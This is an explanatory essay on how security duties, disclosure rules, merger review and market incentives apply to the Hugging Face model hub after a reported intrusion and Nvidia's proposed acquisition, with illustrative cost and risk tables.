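A platform's reach can also matter when a rule sets no threshold. NIS2 requires companies to match their security to their size, their exposure to attack and the social and economic harm an incident could cause. The FTC also considers a company's size and complexity when judging whether its security is reasonable. A regulator could therefore expect stronger security from a hub with 18 million users than from one with 18,000 under the same rule.

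### Does any duty depend on valuation?

The Digital Markets Act comes closest to making a platform's duties depend on market share and company value. Nvidia's offer for Hugging Face is worth about €11.13 billion (Taha, 2026, *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal*), so Hugging Face by itself is far below the Act's €75 billion threshold. But the Act counts the whole corporate group, and Nvidia is the world's most valuable company. Hugging Face would therefore pass the financial test on the day the purchase closed, even if its number of users stayed the same.

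It would still have to meet the user thresholds, unless the European Commission investigated and decided to apply the Act anyway. The Act's duties concern competition and would do little to protect anyone from a malicious model. No major security law appears to make a platform's duties depend on its valuation.

A change of owner has a much larger effect on fines. The NIS2 maximum is €10 million or 2% of the whole group's turnover, whichever is higher. For Hugging Face alone, 2% would be about $3 million, so the €10 million figure would apply. If Nvidia owned it, the maximum would be over $4 billion, because Nvidia had revenue of more than $200 billion in the year to January 2026. Regulators have to keep fines proportionate, so a fine near that maximum is unlikely, but the threat would still be greater.

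### Nvidia's offer

On 3 September 2026, seven weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion, Nvidia announced that it would buy the company. Nvidia would pay $12.93 billion, with about $11.9 billion going to shareholders and up to $1 billion to employees who stay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

Investors valued Hugging Face at $4.5 billion in 2023. Nolan reports that in 2025 the company turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia that would have valued it at $7 billion, reportedly because it didn't want one dominant investor. Delangue has not confirmed the offer.

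Nvidia appears to be paying for Hugging Face's position in the market. The analyst Dan Ives told Fortune (2026) that assets like Hugging Face are scarce. Another analyst, Naveen Chhabra, expects Nvidia to learn which models and datasets are becoming popular before the rest of the industry does (Deutscher, 2026, *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face*). Nvidia also sells more chips when more people train and run open models, which helps now that several of its largest customers are designing their own chips. These reasons would hold even if Hugging Face's security were mediocre, so the price is poor evidence of how secure the platform is.

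Nvidia made four main pledges. Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026) traces three of them to a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator:

- The platform will stay open.
- People will be able to upload and download the models and datasets they choose.
- The platform will keep supporting other companies' chips.

The fourth is that nobody will have to use Nvidia's hardware. Inside the Suits treats this as Jensen Huang's personal promise, but it is also in his announcement on Nvidia's website. Whether the promise was Huang's or the company's briefly seemed to matter in November, when he resigned as chief executive. EconoTimes reports that the board reinstated him and that he returned to the job on 1 December.

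None of the four pledges is about security. Huang wrote that Nvidia's resources "can help improve" the platform's reliability and safety, but he did not commit to specific measures, such as better isolating the machines that open uploads or setting a deadline for telling users about a breach.

The pledges may also be hard to enforce. noze's *NVIDIA acquires Hugging Face* notes that the neutrality commitments it lists come from a blog post, while Hugging Face's software library has the hub's address built in as the default. A false statement in an SEC filing can lead to legal trouble with investors, but that doesn't give a developer who relied on the promise an obvious way to enforce it.

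### Merger review

The price does create one duty, to notify competition authorities. In 2026, American law generally requires companies to report deals worth more than about $134 million and wait for clearance. The EU's main test is based on turnover instead, and requires at least two of the companies to have more than €250 million each within the EU. Hugging Face earns less than that worldwide. A second test lowers the figure to €100 million, which Hugging Face could reach only if most of its revenue came from Europe. The deal may therefore avoid automatic review by the European Commission despite its price, though some national authorities could still examine it.

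The US Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. Reuters relied on two unnamed people for those questions. CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry but not the questions, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026).

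As of 4 December, the deal still needed clearance, and Nvidia expected to complete it in the first half of 2027. The department's reported questions are about competition, and nothing suggests that it is checking whether Hugging Face has fixed the weaknesses behind the July intrusion.

### When would a breach matter to Nvidia's investors?

Hugging Face is privately owned, so it doesn't have to report breaches to the SEC. Nvidia does, and after the purchase its duty would cover Hugging Face's systems. Nvidia would have to decide without unreasonable delay whether a breach was material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. If it decided the breach was material, it would have four business days from that decision to report it.

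Suppose a breach costs Hugging Face $60 million in repairs and lost customers. That is 40% of its annual revenue, though Nvidia takes in as much in less than three hours. Any investor in Hugging Face alone would want to know about the breach.

Accountants often use 5% of profit as a first test of whether a loss is material. Nvidia's profit was more than $100 billion in the year to January 2026, so that threshold would be above $5 billion. Morningstar's *Nvidia* describes even the purchase as immaterial to Nvidia's future results. A breach could therefore harm thousands of organisations and barely show in Nvidia's accounts.

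But the SEC tells companies to look beyond the percentage and also consider harm to their reputation, customer relationships and competitiveness, and the chance of lawsuits or investigations. If intruders stole a rival chipmaker's private models from Hugging Face, the direct cost to Nvidia might be small, but other companies might stop trusting it with their work. Investors could reasonably care about that, or about malicious code in the transformers library, which could reach Nvidia's largest customers.

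Large companies sometimes report breaches that have done them little harm. In January 2024 Microsoft told the SEC that Russian state hackers had read some of its senior leaders' email, and that the incident had not had a material effect on its operations.

An SEC report would be of limited use to Hugging Face's users. It has to describe the incident and its likely effect on the company, but the company can leave out technical details that would make its response harder. Users need to know which files changed and which passwords to replace. Hugging Face chose to publish much of that kind of information in July, and the SEC's rules would not require Nvidia to do the same.

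### Why a company may spend too little on security

A company deciding what to spend on security has a financial reason to consider its own losses and ignore its users'. In simplified form, a security programme is worth buying for the company when:

```
yearly cost  <  reduction in yearly risk  ×  loss the company bears
```

As an invented example, suppose a programme costs $10 million a year and cuts a hub's risk of a serious breach from 10% to 4%. A breach would cost the hub $50 million and its users $950 million.

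| Losses the hub takes into account | Loss from one breach | Average yearly saving | Is the programme worth $10 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | $50 million | $3 million | No |
| Its own and one-eighth of its users' | $169 million | $10.1 million | Just |
| Its own and all of its users' | $1 billion | $60 million | Yes |

A hub that considers only its own losses rejects the programme, although everyone together would be $50 million a year better off with it. Economists call the users' losses an externality, a cost that falls on people other than the decision-maker. Terms of service that limit a hub's liability to a year's fees leave those losses with users. The table also shows that, in this case, the law would need to make the hub bear only an eighth of its users' losses for the hub to accept the programme.

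A high valuation can narrow the gap because the owners have more to lose. If a breach would reduce the value of a $4.5 billion company by 5%, the owners stand to lose $225 million, which would justify the programme even if they didn't care about the users.

That only works if investors punish breaches, which they sometimes do. In 2017 Verizon cut its price for Yahoo's internet business by $350 million after Yahoo disclosed two huge thefts of user data. But Hugging Face agreed to sell for nearly three times its 2023 valuation soon after the worst known breach in its history, and Forlini suspects the publicity helped by making the company better known. The breach may have lowered Nvidia's offer, but not by enough for outsiders to see, and nobody knows what Nvidia would have offered without it.

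### Does competition help?

A company has another reason to protect its customers when they can leave. The best evidence comes from ordinary software. In *Competition and Patching of Security Vulnerabilities*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) found that companies released fixes for a flaw faster when more of their rivals' products shared it.

Companies also released fixes faster when the flaw affected companies in other markets. Those companies couldn't have taken their customers, so competition for sales doesn't explain the speed. A more likely explanation is that the first published fix alerts attackers, so everyone else has to hurry. Another study from the same year, by Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, found that public disclosure made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment.

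Concentration may be less harmful than these results suggest. *The Effect of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2017) found that web browser makers fixed flaws faster when the market was more concentrated, although the benefit shrank for a very dominant company.

All three studies measured how quickly companies fixed known flaws, which outsiders can easily check. But competition is unlikely to improve most of a hub's security, because buyers can't see it and so can't compare it. They can compare prices and download speeds, but nobody outside Hugging Face could have known before July that many of its clusters shared one administrator credential.

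Leaving Hugging Face would also be difficult. Channel Insider's *Nvidia Buys Hugging Face in $12.9 Billion AI Deal* (2026) reports that Delangue describes it as a safeguard that much of the company's technology is open source. Presumably he means that others could copy the software if Nvidia misused the platform. They would still have to attract the publishers of 3 million models and persuade developers to change the default address in their software.

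### Should duties grow with reach?

Scanning a model costs about the same whether ten people download it or ten million, so the cost per user falls as a platform grows. A large hub can also detect attacks that no single user could, such as hundreds of new accounts liking the same model. Requiring the hub to check models is much cheaper than expecting 200,000 companies to do the same checks separately, and most of those companies wouldn't do them.

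The rule could also apply to publishers. In 2022 PyPI, the main site for Python packages, labelled the top 1% of projects by downloads as critical and required their maintainers to log in with a second proof of identity, such as a security key. One volunteer, who objected to doing security work without pay, deleted a package with millions of monthly downloads and uploaded it again to lose the label. This broke other people's software. PyPI kept the requirement, and by the start of 2024 it had extended it to everyone.

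Hugging Face could begin by protecting the few thousand models that account for half of its downloads. This would make it harder to take over an established publisher's account, but it would not have stopped the fake Privacy Filter, which became popular in less than a day. Duties based on past popularity protect against account theft and platform break-ins much better than against new malicious uploads.

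Any measure of a hub's reach will also be imperfect, because neither registered users nor download counts include everyone who depends on it. A law that counts only direct users could miss a small hub that supplies several large companies.

### Would new duties protect the biggest hub from competitors?

A rule meant to control the dominant platform could drive out its smaller competitors, because much of the cost of following a rule is the same for every company. If audits and legal advice cost $5 million a year, they would take about 3% of Hugging Face's current revenue and a negligible share of Nvidia's, but they would take all the revenue of a new hub that earned $5 million.

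Something like this happened when GDPR took effect in 2018. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers within a week. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so concentration rose by 17%. The overall effect had faded by the end of the year, but it lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely.

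But GDPR applies to companies of every size. A duty that applies only above a certain reach would exempt new hubs, so the evidence supports setting a high threshold.

The burden on openness is a more serious problem. A hub that had to pay for harm caused by its users' uploads might stop accepting models from strangers, which would shut out students and small research groups as well as criminals. Investors already see regulation as a risk to the business. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face* reports that Nvidia warned in its filing of possible restrictions on open models, many of which come from China.

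This objection is strong against liability for users' uploads but much weaker against duties to secure the hub's own systems, because giving each cluster a separate administrator credential would not restrict anyone's freedom to publish.

### Would a rich owner make the platform safer?

Storing millions of models, scanning them and tracking where they came from is expensive. SiliconANGLE describes doing this with about $150 million in revenue as "a structural problem". Nick Patience, an analyst at the Futurum Group, told CIO Dive that the deal could give the platform more resources for security.

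GitHub is an encouraging precedent. After Microsoft bought it in 2018, GitHub made its scanning for leaked passwords free for public repositories and began requiring contributors to use two-factor authentication. Nvidia also makes much of the software that model-serving platforms run on, so it has engineers who know that software.

But money doesn't guarantee good security. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login tokens and read American officials' email. A US government review board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. In 2022 a criminal group stole data from Nvidia, including certificates that attackers then used to make malware look like genuine Nvidia software.

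A wealthier owner can afford more security but doesn't necessarily gain more from it. In the example above, the $10 million programme saves the hub $3 million a year whether its owner is rich or poor. Nvidia might still pay for the programme, since a breach could also damage its much larger chip business, but that depends on how closely customers associate the two businesses.

Any benefit will also take time. American merger law prevents Nvidia from taking control of Hugging Face before clearance, so Hugging Face has to finish its repairs as an independent company. The period around a merger can also carry a higher risk of breaches. *M&A Effect on Data Breaches in Hospitals* (Clement, 2023) found that merging American hospitals had about a 6% chance of a breach during the two years around the deal, compared with 3% at other times. Hospitals are very different from AI companies, but when either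 merge, they have to connect unfamiliar computer systems and may lose the staff who understand them.

### One strong hub or many weaker ones?

Splitting users among many hubs limits how many of them one break-in can reach. Geer, Bace and colleagues (2003) made a similar argument about Microsoft Windows in *CyberInsecurity*, warning that when nearly everyone runs the same software, one flaw can disable nearly all of their computers.

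Suppose, using invented figures, that one well-defended hub serves a million organisations and has a 2% chance of a serious breach each year. The alternative is ten smaller hubs that each serve 100,000 organisations. They can't afford such good defences, so each has a 5% chance.

| | One large hub | Ten small hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one breach in a year | 2% | 40% |
| Organisations exposed by one breach | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
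| Average number exposed per year | 20,000 | 50,000 |

The large hub is better on average, but its rare failures are ten times as big. A failure that affects everyone at once is harder to recover from, so its harm may be more than ten times as great. With these numbers, the small hubs are the better choice only if a breach of the large hub would do more than 25 times the harm of a breach of a small one. That is possible if hospitals, banks and government agencies all depend on the same hub, but it is a strong assumption.

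Smaller hubs seem to have weaker defences, at least against malicious uploads. Of the four sites that Pradhan and colleagues tested, only Hugging Face flagged any of their malicious models. The test covered one kind of attack and did not measure how well the sites protect their own systems.

Having many hubs would also help less than the table suggests if they copied models from one another or relied on the same software, as they often do now.

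A cheaper way to get some of the benefit is to leave the models where they are and have universities, cloud companies and governments each keep their own list of the hashes of popular models. An intruder who replaced a file at Hugging Face would then also have to alter all of those lists to avoid detection. Users' software would have to check the lists before loading a model, and somebody would have to pay to maintain them.
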